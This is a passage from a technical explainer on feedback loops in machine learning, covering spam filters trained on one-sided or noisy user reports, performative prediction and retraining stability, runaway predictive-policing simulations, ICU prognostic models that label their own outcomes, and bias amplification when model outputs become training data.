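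Meyer compared this recommendation with training on every message, using 92,189 emails from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which ran public comparisons of spam filters. With the recommended training, missed spam fell from 4.27% to 1.47%, but the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes marked as spam rose from 0.26% to 0.86%. Meyer had expected a clearer improvement because earlier tests had always favoured the recommended training. He suspected that the extra false positives came from another change he had made, letting the filter use pairs of words as well as single words. The test also forced the filter to label every message as spam or legitimate, with no unsure folder.

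### Why one-sided feedback cripples a perceptron

If nobody opens the junk folder, a spam filter gets feedback only on the messages it delivers to the inbox, even if users report all the spam they see there. D. Sculley found in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) that this one-sided feedback can cripple mistake-driven learners such as the perceptron.

The only mistakes users correct are spam messages in the inbox. Each correction raises the weights of the words in the message, and no visible mistake ever lowers them. If a filter's weights all start at zero and it junks any message whose word weights sum to more than zero, three messages are enough to cause a permanent error. The right-hand column shows the perceptron with margins, a variant that also updates on a correctly sorted message if its score is within 1 of the threshold.

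| Message | Perceptron | Perceptron with a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "lunch Tuesday" (legitimate) | Score 0, inbox. No change | Score 0, inbox. "lunch" and "Tuesday" fall to −1 |
| "urgent invoice" (spam) | Score 0, inbox. "urgent" and "invoice" rise to 1 | Score 0, inbox. "urgent" and "invoice" rise to 1 |
| "invoice Tuesday" (legitimate) | Score 1, junk. No label, so no change | Score 0, inbox. "invoice" falls to 0, "Tuesday" to −2 |

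The ordinary perceptron will junk "invoice Tuesday" every time it arrives. If the user had corrected the first such mistake, the weight of "invoice" would have dropped back to zero. The margin variant avoids this error because it also learned from the lunch message, which it had sorted correctly but with low confidence. Learning from correctly sorted messages requires a reliable label for every message in the inbox, which Gmail did not have.

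### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992), gave this problem its best-known mathematical form. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the example behind the name, in which a worker at a packing plant judges apples by appearance and learns whether one is good only by tasting it. For a spam filter, tasting an apple means delivering a message to the inbox.

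Their solution is to taste some of the apples that look bad. They showed how to convert an ordinary learner by randomly reversing some of its rejections, with a probability that declines over time. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) gives the probability in one version as

√((m + 1)/t),

where m is the number of mistakes and t the number of apples tasted so far. After 24 mistakes and 10,000 tastings, the learner would taste 5% of the apples it wanted to reject. If it made no more mistakes, the share would fall to 0.5% after a million tastings.

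*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proved that any set of rules learnable from full feedback can also be learned from one-sided feedback without randomness. But one-sided feedback leads to more mistakes. Suppose one rule in the set is always right. With full feedback, the best learner makes at most L mistakes however many messages arrive, where L is the set's Littlestone dimension, a measure of its complexity. With one-sided feedback, the paper's limit for a randomised learner grows in proportion to √(LT) for T messages. If L is 25 and the constant of proportionality is 1, the limit is 500 mistakes in 10,000 messages (5%) and 5,000 in a million (0.5%).

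Delivering a sample of junked messages to check the filter can annoy users. In the earlier 10,000-message example, the filter junks 3,850 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. Delivering a random 5% of these would give people about 193 more spam messages and reveal two or three of the filter's mistakes. A provider could instead ask volunteers to vote on selected messages, including some the filter has marked as spam, as the patent *Feedback loop for spam prevention* proposes.

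### Asking about the doubtful messages

In *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, Sculley reports that the apple-tasting conversion may request more labels than it needs for good performance. He tested label-efficient learning, which requests labels mainly for messages the classifier is unsure of, and unmodified margin-based learners. To his surprise, the margin-based learners needed no special exploration, because they learn from uncertain messages near the boundary as well as from mistakes. Both methods could be significantly more effective than the apple-tasting conversion, even when one class was rare.

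A companion paper, Sculley (2007), in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, explains one way to choose the messages. If p is a message's score and zero is the boundary between spam and legitimate mail, the filter asks for a label with probability

b/(b + |p|),

where b is a positive number that controls how often it asks. With b = 0.1, it always asks about a message with a score of 0, asks half the time at 0.1, and asks one time in ten at 0.9. When the message is on its way to the junk folder, asking means showing it to the user.

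A simpler rule is to ask for a label only when the score is within a fixed distance of zero. Sculley points out that a bad filter could then be "never in doubt, but never correct", and would receive no labels. This didn't happen in his tests, because the classifiers changed gradually and tended to make uncertain mistakes before confident ones. On two TREC collections, with 92,189 and 37,822 messages, his methods did better than asking about a random sample.

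Cormack and Mojdeh later tried a similar approach with a real user, who over about nine months labelled messages that the filter had put in a separate folder because their classification was uncertain. The folder received 3,843 of 266,424 messages, or 1.4%. The filter missed 0.04% of the spam, compared with 0.81% for a leading webmail service at the same rate of false positives. This is impressive for so little labelling, but the result comes from only one user, who was willing to label the messages.

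Uncertain messages may not reveal every mistake. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) proved in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* that a learner that accepts only what currently looks good may never recover from an unlucky start. In their example, one kind of case makes up a tenth of the total, shares nothing with the others, and is only just good enough to accept.

Suppose readers' ratings of a newsletter of this kind have a true average 0.1 points above the cutoff for delivery and a standard deviation of 1. After 100 ratings, the observed average has about a 16% chance of being below the cutoff. If it is, the filter stops delivering the newsletter and never gets another rating. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by adding an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate, so the learner keeps accepting doubtful cases until it has enough data to reject them.

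Sculley's good results are consistent with this theorem. Most emails share words, senders or formatting with others, so a filter can learn something about rejected messages from the ones it delivers. The danger is greatest for legitimate mail unlike anything else in the inbox, such as messages in a language the recipient rarely uses.

### When the reports are wrong

The reports discussed so far have been correct, but people also make mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz (2009) write in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that people asked to classify messages get 3% to 7% of them wrong. They suspected that labels from a "report spam" button are less accurate if unreported messages are treated as legitimate. For comparison, the best filters had error rates of about 0.5% when trained on accurate labels.

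Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, found that wrong labels could harm or even break the best filters of the time. They could largely protect the filters against labels reversed at random, but errors by real people remained a difficult problem.

One likely reason is that different people make the same mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz had two volunteer labels for each of 80,476 messages, and careful labels to check them against. Each set of volunteer labels was wrong on about 7% of messages. If the errors had been independent, both volunteers would have been wrong on about 380 messages, but both were wrong on 1,467. A filter can average out random errors over many similar messages, but it will learn errors that keep occurring on the same kind of message.

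Wrong labels also make it harder to tell whether a new filter is better. In an example from the same paper, 6% of the labels are wrong. A filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could appear to have one between 5.5% and 6.5%, and a filter with a true rate of 1% could appear to have one between 5% and 7%. The worse filter might therefore appear more accurate.

In Microsoft's blog post *The Merits and Hazards of Two-Point Filtering*, a spam analyst discusses filters that train on user reports without checking them. He accepts that a large community sees new spam sooner than a small team of analysts can, and that users eventually correct one another's mistakes. But he prefers fewer, more accurate labellers, because a filter can misplace a lot of mail before those corrections arrive. In his experience, users very often call spam legitimate and less often make the opposite mistake. Cormack and Kołcz's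 volunteers did the reverse, calling 10.5% of legitimate mail spam and 4.2% of spam legitimate. They were judging strangers' email, though, so it was hard for them to recognise newsletters the recipients had signed up for.

Designers must also guard against deliberate manipulation. Taylor and colleagues note that sorting the spam folder by score could help users find mistakes but would also help spammers test their messages.

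### Labels that don't depend on users

Stalwart, an open-source mail server, can create its own training examples to supplement user reports. Stalwart's *Automatic learning* says this is needed because users report slowly and a new server has few reports. The server creates an example only when it has strong evidence that is independent of the classifier. The documentation warns that a wrong example will train the classifier incorrectly.

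Spam traps are the most reliable source of spam examples because nobody uses these addresses for real correspondence, so any mail they receive is spam. By default, Stalwart adds a message as a spam example if it was sent to a trap and the filter classified it as spam. It does the same if the filter classified a message as spam and the sending server's address is on at least two separate blocklists. Administrators can require more blocklists or turn this source off.

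Evidence that mail is legitimate is harder to find. Stalwart uses messages that the filter classified as spam but another rule delivered because the recipient knew the sender, and trains the filter on them as legitimate mail. Either the sender must be authenticated and in the recipient's address book, or the message must be a reply in a conversation the recipient has written in. The filter can thus learn from its errors without anyone having to open the junk folder.

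Stalwart can also learn from a separate AI classifier's verdicts, though this is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, Stalwart learns from only a fraction of the AI's confident verdicts. Each of these verdicts must agree with the final classification, and the ordinary classifier must have been uncertain about the message.

These rules avoid treating a lack of user reports as approval, but they don't cover all mail equally. With the default settings, every automatic training example comes from a message that the filter classified as spam. Spam that it delivers becomes a training example only if a user reports it. If the filter junks a legitimate first message from a stranger, it can't use the address book or an earlier conversation to detect the mistake.

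## When does a loop settle, oscillate or run away?

Suppose a navigation app predicts the delay on a road, and its engineers retrain it every week on the delays that drivers actually met. The prediction affects the delay because some drivers react to it. In the simplest case, each retraining follows the rule

next prediction = a + k × current prediction,

where a is the delay in minutes if the app predicts none, and k is the change in the delay for each minute it predicts. For the app, k is negative, because drivers avoid a road with a long predicted delay. For a video service that promotes whatever it expects people to watch longest, k is positive, because promotion increases watch time. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses both kinds of feedback with an equation of this form.

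With a = 10 and a first prediction of 5, the value of k alone decides what happens.

| k | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 16.25 | 18.13 | 19.06 | 19.53 | Settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.88 | 6.56 | 6.72 | Swings die away around 6.67 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 29.2 | 45.04 | 64.05 | 86.86 | Runs away |
| −1.2 | 5 | 4 | 5.2 | 3.76 | 5.49 | 3.41 | Swings grow |

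Retraining doesn't change a prediction that equals a/(1 − k). For any other prediction, each retraining multiplies the difference from that value by k, so the prediction moves closer to it when k is between −1 and 1. When k is negative, the prediction alternates between being above and below that value, which causes the swings.

A loop that settles may take a long time to do so. At k = 0.5, the prediction is within 0.1 of its final value after eight retrainings. At k = 0.95, getting that close takes 148 retrainings, or almost three years of weekly updates. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that in practice people stop retraining once the updates fall below some threshold. When k is close to 1, this can mean stopping too early. At k = 0.95, the prediction is still 1.9 short of its final value after an update of 0.1.

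Real quantities also have limits. In the last row of the table, the app would predict a negative delay after the thirteenth retraining. If the delay can't fall below zero, the app ends up predicting 0 and 10 minutes in alternate weeks.

The spam filter that inverts its predictions at every retraining is a borderline case. If its accuracy is q, its accuracy after the next retraining is 1 − q, so a = 1 and k = −1, and the oscillation stays the same size.

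Smaller updates can stop an oscillation. Suppose the engineers move the app's prediction only halfway towards the newly fitted value each week. With k = −1.2, the rule becomes 5 − 0.1 × current prediction, and the predictions go from 5 to 4.5, 4.55 and 4.545, where they settle. Halving the video service's updates slows the runaway but doesn't stop it, because with k = 1.2 the rule becomes 5 + 1.1 × current prediction.

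### The general condition

Most models have many parameters, and people's reactions can change the whole mix of cases. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the mathematics to this setting and gave the field its name. In performative prediction, cases come from D(θ), a distribution that depends on the parameters θ of the deployed model. Retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss, a measure of prediction error, on data from the previous model:

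θ(next) = the θ′ that minimises the average of loss(z; θ′) over cases z from D(θ).

Three quantities determine whether the loop settles. The first is the sensitivity ε, which limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters move by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The earth mover's distance measures how far the distribution moves. If the old and new distributions were piles of earth, it would be the least work needed to reshape one into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far.

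The other two quantities describe the loss. Training uses the loss's gradient, which is its slope with respect to the parameters. The loss is β-smooth if the gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters. It is γ-strongly convex if it is bowl-shaped and curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ. For a given β, the larger γ is, the less a change in the data can move the best parameters.

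Perdomo and colleagues proved that if two different models are each retrained on their own data, the distance between them is multiplied by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges to a single model whenever

ε < γ/β.

The one-number equation is the special case in which the model gives everyone the same prediction θ, the outcome y is exactly a + kθ, and the loss is the squared error (y − θ)². The best fit to the new data is a + kθ, which becomes the next prediction. The sensitivity is |k|, and β and γ both equal 2, so the condition is that k must be between −1 and 1.

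The loss function's curvature matters because, without it, a loop can fail to settle even when people barely react to the model. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the loss is proportional to y × θ, with θ restricted to values from −1 to 1, and the outcome y is εθ. The loss is a straight line in θ, so the best parameter is always at one end of the range. If the first model has θ = 0.1, the outcome is slightly positive and retraining moves θ to −1. The outcome is then negative, so retraining moves θ to 1. θ keeps alternating between −1 and 1 forever, even if ε is only 0.001.

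A loop that fails the condition can still settle. Perdomo and colleagues simulated lending with real records for 18,357 people, assuming that applicants would adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the simulated reaction was weak and diverged when it was strong. They also tried updating the model by one small step after each deployment. This method also settled when the reaction was weak, even though every reaction strength they tested was above the limit below which their theorem guarantees convergence for that method.

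### A stable model may not be the best one

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of any model when each model is evaluated on the data it produces.

A coin-flipping example from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted here to students, shows the difference. Suppose two equally large groups take a course, and without predictions 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would pass. Teachers see the predictions and give more attention to students they expect to do well, so the pass rate rises or falls by 0.3 points for each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50%.

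| Model | Predicted pass rates | Actual pass rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 64.3% and 35.7% | 64.3% and 35.7% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 75% and 25% | 67.5% and 32.5% | 0.2250 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right for each group. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups, but it has a lower error because this makes the results more predictable. It also causes more students in the second group to fail. Ordinary retraining would move the next model back towards the stable one, since the data would show pass rates of 67.5% and 32.5%.

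The stable and optimal models can't be far apart if predictions have little influence on the data. For a strongly convex loss, Perdomo and colleagues showed that the distance between the two models' parameters is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data, ε limits how quickly the data distribution changes with the model's parameters, and γ measures how strongly convex the loss is. Here ε is 0.3, which is large enough to matter.

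### When the response jumps at a cutoff

Sensitivity is low only if similar models produce similar data. This condition fails when people act on a cutoff. For example, a school might tutor every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%. If a slightly different model predicts 51% for a student instead of 49%, the student doesn't get a tutor, which may change whether they graduate.

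In an extreme case, all students are alike, everyone with a tutor graduates, and nobody else does. If the model predicts a 0% chance of graduating, the school tutors everyone and they all graduate. After retraining on that year's results, the model predicts 100%, so nobody gets a tutor and nobody graduates. The predictions alternate between 0% and 100% forever, and no prediction is stable. Perdomo and colleagues gave this example in abstract form.

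Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that such jumps are common in practice. They cite a study of Wisconsin public schools that they say found a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff for extra help. Such a jump would count against the assumption of a smooth response, but it does not show that the Wisconsin model oscillated.

Farina and Perdomo's solution is to choose at random among several models. They use regret, which is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. Several standard training methods have an average regret that falls towards zero. Farina and Perdomo proved that choosing at random among the models from such a method becomes stable, meaning that no single model would do better on the resulting data. The proof holds however people respond.

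In the school example, one such method is to retrain on the results from all past years instead of only the latest. Starting from 0%, the predictions are then 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%, and they gradually settle around 50%. The school tutors everyone in some years and nobody in others, so a prediction of about 50% is right on average. But always predicting 0% would lead the school to tutor every student, and they would all graduate, even though that prediction would have the largest possible error. Stability and low loss describe only the predictions, and a school would presumably care more about how many students graduate.

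Randomising is also the practical way to avoid the difficulty of computing a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one can be PPAD-hard when predictions have a strong influence, even if the response has no jumps. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving PPAD-hard problems.

The first version of the randomised method could need thousands of deployments, but a large platform may be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε now stands for the permitted error. For ten parameters and an error of 0.01, that is about 46 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, compared with about 10,000 for the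 general version of the earlier method. A model with a million parameters would need millions. The new method also needs a convex loss, which most neural networks lack.

The same paper shows that at the boundary of the original condition, where εβ/γ equals 1, averaging the parameters of the randomly chosen models gives a single stable model if the loss and the response are otherwise well behaved. For example, in the one-number equation with a = 10 and k = −1, retraining can alternate between 4 and 6 forever, but their average, 5, is stable.

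### Strong influence without runaway

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the condition when only some of the data responds to the model. If a fixed share of the data never responds, the factor εβ/γ shrinks by that share. For example, if a quarter of the video service's viewers never see its promotions, k falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and predicted watch time settles at 100 minutes instead of growing without limit.

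Hardt shows that the engineers can also tame the loop through training. Regularisation adds a penalty for large predictions, usually to stop a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of strength δ, the rule becomes

next prediction = (a + k × current prediction)/(1 + δ),

which settles whenever the size of k is less than 1 + δ. For a = 10, k = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, it settles at 33.3 minutes. But when the service predicts 33.3 minutes, people watch for 50, so the predictions stay wrong by a third.

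Hardt argues that the loop preserves the videos' ranking but not their absolute numbers. A better video with a = 20 would settle at 66.7, twice as high as the first. This works if promotion affects all videos equally. If k is only 0.5 for the better video, the same formula gives 20, below the worse video's 33.3, because promotion boosts the worse video more.

If only the ranking matters, the engineers can rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proved that the ranking then approaches the one based on quality, however strong the positive feedback, provided the feedback is equally strong for every video and the first predictions are not exactly opposed to quality. If clicks depend 90% on the service's own ranking and 10% on quality, the proof guarantees that the error, measured as an angle, shrinks by roughly a tenth at each retraining. Reducing the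 error to a tenth of its original size could therefore take about 22 retrainings.

Engineers can calculate the strength of the feedback, k, before a loop runs away by dividing one change in the prediction by the change before it. In the table's third row, the first three predictions are 5, 16 and 29.2, so the changes are 11 and 13.2, and k is 13.2 / 11, or 1.2. Hardt's calculation fails if a or k changes between predictions, as might happen on a video service during a school holiday.

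These 2026 results on randomising, regularising and rescaling are theorems about idealised loops. They widen the range of cases in which these remedies should work, but none of the papers shows that they stabilise a deployed product.

### Runaway through selection

A loop can also run away when predictions don't affect outcomes. *Closing the Loop*, a short companion to the classification by Pagan and colleagues, lists performative prediction under loops that change outcomes, but lists the best-known model of predictive policing under loops that change which cases reach the training set.

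That model comes from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017). One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains a ball for every recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, a new ball of that colour goes into the urn. The other area produces no records that day, even if crimes occur there.

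Patrols don't settle at half each even when both areas have the same crime rate. When A has 70% of the balls, it gets 70% of the patrols and, on average, 70% of the new balls. In the one-number equation, a = 0 and k = 1, so nothing pulls the split back to the middle. The final split is random and depends on the initial records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

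Now suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share of the patrols approaches 100%. With equal patrols, officers record 11 crimes in B for every 10 in A, so B gets more patrols, which widen the gap further. The correct split, in proportion to crime, would be 52.4% for B and 47.6% for A.

The proof describes the long run, which can take a very long time to arrive. If the police used only the latest month's records, and had enough of them to ignore chance, the ratio of patrols would grow by a tenth each month and reach nine to one after about 23 months. The urn keeps every old record, so each new one changes the ratio less. Starting from one to one, the ratio reaches two to one only after B's records have multiplied 2,048-fold. With ten initial records for each area and one patrol a day, that would take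 roughly 790 years on average.

Forgetting old records makes the runaway much faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past records and estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. By those rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

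Calls from residents weaken the loop because they can come from either area, wherever the officer is. Suppose the two areas have equal crime, and the police give calls and officers' discoveries equal weight. A's share of the new records is then 1/3 + 1/3 × its share of the patrols, so k falls from 1 to 1/3 and the patrols settle at an even split. For the two Oakland areas, the paper's formula gives the first one 59.9% of the patrols, which is still wrong, but by only about three percentage points.

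### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records of the crimes that officers discover in each area, in proportion to the area's share of patrols. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the police discard 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding the new one only if the two drawn balls differ in colour.

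Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%. Out of 100 patrols, 90 go to A and find nine crimes, and ten go to B and find one. On average, 0.9 crime records are kept from each area. The retained records correctly show equal crime, but more than eight out of ten records are discarded. Inverse propensity weighting would correct the same bias without dropping any records, though neither method helps with an area that gets no patrols.

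The researchers also tested the correction on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other American cities used. PredPol assumes that each crime, like an earthquake, temporarily raises the chance of another nearby. In 300 one-year simulations, the uncorrected program's patrol shares varied widely and did not settle at the right values. With the correction, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right values. The correction filters only the program's input, so a police force could apply it without access to the program's code.

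### Do the simulations exaggerate?

The simulations probably overstate what happens in real cities. Patrols in the urn model never prevent crime, but Perdomo and colleagues point out that real patrols may deter it, which would reduce records from heavily patrolled areas and counteract the runaway. Drug offences are also unusually prone to the loop because, unlike burglaries, they rarely have a victim who calls the police.

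The urn model is also a crude description of policing. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it has only two areas and uses only counts of crimes, while a real system may use other information. They add that types of crime may differ in how often people report them and officers discover them. A real commander can also ignore the program or send officers elsewhere in response to complaints.

The simulations are too optimistic, however, because they assume that residents' calls and officers' discoveries both reflect true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues cite evidence that reporting is noisy and differs by area and type of crime. If people in one area call the police half as often about the same crimes, patrols will shift away from that area, and the proposed correction may no longer work.

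Newer work has not resolved this. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared several ways of allocating patrols in Baltimore, again in simulation, and found that officers were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day. Uneven patrols are not necessarily wrong, since crime is uneven too. To measure a runaway in a real city, researchers would need patrol logs from before and after the police adopted the software, and a measure of crime that doesn't depend on police records, such as a survey of victims.

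## What happens when a model's predictions become its next training labels?

When doctors act on a model's predictions, they can change the outcomes from which the next model learns. This can happen even if the hospital records what happens to every patient it treats. Police data have a different problem, because police have few records of crime in places they rarely patrol.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail, is costly and can cause serious complications, so a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors don't offer such patients ECMO, more of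 them die, and the model, retrained on the next five years of records, predicts a 0% chance.

The deaths happened, so nobody checking the records would find a wrong label. But the records can't show how many of these patients ECMO would have saved. This is self-labelling, as when a spam filter's engineers count unreported mail as legitimate.

### A simulation with intensive-care records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of loop using data from about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. Their models used 47 features, such as heart rate and blood glucose, to predict whether a patient would die. About 10% of the patients died.

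The researchers trained a first model on the earliest records and updated it with later ones. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, they changed the label to "died" with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model. They left all other labels alone, reasoning that a patient wrongly predicted to survive will get treatment and die anyway.

With full trust, the false positive rate (here the share of survivors for whom the model predicts death) kept growing. The researchers reset the model's threshold after every update to hold the rate at 20%, but this didn't work because they had to set the threshold using the altered records.

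A simplified calculation shows why that fails. Suppose 900 patients a year would survive, and the first model predicts death for 180 of them. If doctors trust it fully, all 180 enter the records as deaths, which leaves 720 recorded survivors. The next model predicts death for patients like the 180, and for 20% of the 720 as well. That makes 324 false alarms, or 36% of the true survivors, although the rate in the records is still 20%. If engineers train on only the newest year and every model ranks patients in the same order, the true rate follows

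next rate = 0.2 + 0.8 × trust × current rate.

| Trust | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 28% | 31.2% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 20% | 34.4% | 44.8% | 52.2% | 71.4% |
| 100% | 20% | 36% | 48.8% | 59.0% | 100% |

Scepticism also slowed the growth in the full simulation. The researchers then let the simulated doctors' trust fall as the model's false positive rate rose, which they considered more realistic. This helped with one type of model but not with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The doctors judged the random forest by its errors on the original training records. Its threshold rose with each update, so it made fewer false alarms on those records and the doctors trusted it more.

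The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, can also hide the problem. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, it can stay stable while the false positive rate climbs, as happened with a logistic regression model.

The random forest's AUC did fall. Without the loop, a model updated every year did much better than one left unchanged since 1997, but with the loop it did worse. Retraining on all records, including the original ones, limited the growth in false positives because many of the labels were still correct. Retraining on only the past year was among the worst methods, although earlier researchers had recommended it for adapting to a change in the hospital's record system.

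The best remedy was to discard every new case in which the model had predicted death, which worked almost as well as removing exactly the altered labels. Randomly discarding enough recorded deaths to return their share to its original level worked nearly as well as the best remedy. Discarding the least confident predictions of death worked less well than discarding recorded deaths at random.

These results may not carry over to other hospitals. Discarding the predicted deaths improved the AUC even without a feedback loop, so Adam and colleagues warn that the benefit depends heavily on the data. Discarding them also means that the only new deaths in the training set are those the model failed to predict. If the original records were left out, the next model would learn about deaths only from those missed cases.

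The researchers describe their study as a worst-case analysis. Real doctors would often continue treatment despite a wrong prediction of death, and some patients would survive even if treatment stopped.

### When a warning prevents the death

When a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors usually try to prevent the death. If they succeed, the record shows a very sick patient who survived, and a model retrained on enough such records will underestimate the danger. Balcarcel and colleagues describe such a model as a victim of its own success, because the records make the warnings that saved the most lives look inaccurate.

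Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one test, doctors prevented the death after only 5% of the model's correct warnings. The researchers set the warning threshold to catch 90% of deaths. After one retraining, the share of survivors whom the model correctly identified fell from 44% to 27%, and its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance roughly stabilised after one or two retrainings.

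That is a large decline for so few prevented deaths. However, the simulation also changed 1% of correctly predicted survivals into deaths, to represent patients whom doctors neglected because of the prediction. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, the warnings would prevent four or five deaths and neglect would cause about four. Some of the decline may therefore come from neglect.

A model can also damage the data for a different model. In another test, Vaid and colleagues simulated doctors acting on a model's warnings of kidney injury, which can lead to death. When the simulated doctors prevented the injury after half of the correct warnings, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the records changed to survivals. A new model trained on the changed records to predict death correctly identified 54% of survivors instead of 63%.

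The researchers tried recording which patients' care the predictions had changed, and tried excluding those patients from training. Neither method fully restored the models' performance. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci (2025) also suggests that excluding outcomes the model may have influenced could help.

Compared with the loop that Adam and colleagues studied, this one can correct itself to some extent. If the retrained model warns doctors less often, more patients die, and the next model can relearn the danger from deaths that the earlier warnings would have prevented.

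### Why random labels can be more stable than the best guess

People can also pass on a model's labels by publishing them. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) describes a program that tags photos. Some users accept its tags and others write their own. Engineers then collect all the photos and their tags from the internet and train the next version on them.

Suppose a set of photos shows women who work in hospitals, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, and nothing in the photos reveals which is which. The most accurate program tags everyone as a nurse and is right 67% of the time. If users double the set by adding photos the program has tagged, the share of nurse tags rises from 67% to 83%. A program that chose "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would keep the share at 67% but be right only 56% of the time.

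Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if its models have nearly the same bias as their training data, whatever labels the data contain. Let δ be the largest difference, and let s be the share of new labels that come from the model. At worst, each retraining adds δ to the bias in the data. Labels from people add no bias, so only a share s of the model's current excess bias carries over:

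next excess bias = δ + s × current excess bias.

This has the same form as the equation for the navigation app's predictions, and it settles at δ/(1 − s). Taori and Hashimoto proved that the excess bias stays at or below this limit in every round. The limit is 2δ if half of the new labels come from the model and 5δ if 80% do, and there is no limit if all of them do.

They tested the theory by repeatedly training real models on a growing data set. The first test used small pictures, half of which showed dogs. After about 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the model classified as dogs had risen by only 0.3 percentage points when 50% of the labels came from the model, and 0.8 points when 80% did. Accuracy improved by 2.4 and 1.6 points respectively, because the training set had grown tenfold.

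The second test used photographs of activities in which the data set showed women more often than men. People had labelled 70% of the subjects as female, but the first model labelled 90% as female. With δ at about 20 points, the limits were above 100%, so they ruled nothing out. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 95% of subjects as female when half of the labels came from the model, and 97% when 80% did. Most of the distortion was present before the loop began. For activities that showed mostly men, the model came to label more subjects as male.

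The third test used GPT-2, a small language model, to complete sentences. Beam search, which looks for the most probable completion, often produced repetitive text full of quotation marks. The average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7, compared with 0.1 in human text. This increase was faster than the theorem allows for a faithful method. With nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the most likely candidates, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

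A model that fits its training data almost perfectly can behave like a sampler even if it always gives its top answer. Taori and Hashimoto used this to stabilise beam search by training GPT-2 for five times as long. The final average number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the coherence score also fell, from 0.35 to 0.26, and the share of memorised text rose from 11% to 25%.

Stability here means only that the bias doesn't grow much. With nucleus sampling, for instance, the share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5%, below the human level of 23% but above zero. The experiments also assumed that people publish everything the model produces. In practice, people may discard bad outputs or prefer the biased ones.

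### When old predictions look like true labels

Engineers often can't tell which labels came from people. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that used AI-text detectors on Medium and Quora posts. It estimated that the share written by AI rose from about 2% in early 2022 to between 37% and 39% by October 2024, though such detectors make mistakes.

The replay setting is a worst-case version of this problem. In each round, a learner publishes a rule for classifying cases. An adversary then picks a case and reveals either its true label or the label that one of the learner's earlier rules would have given it. The learner isn't told which kind of label it received, and its errors count as mistakes only when the revealed label is the true one.

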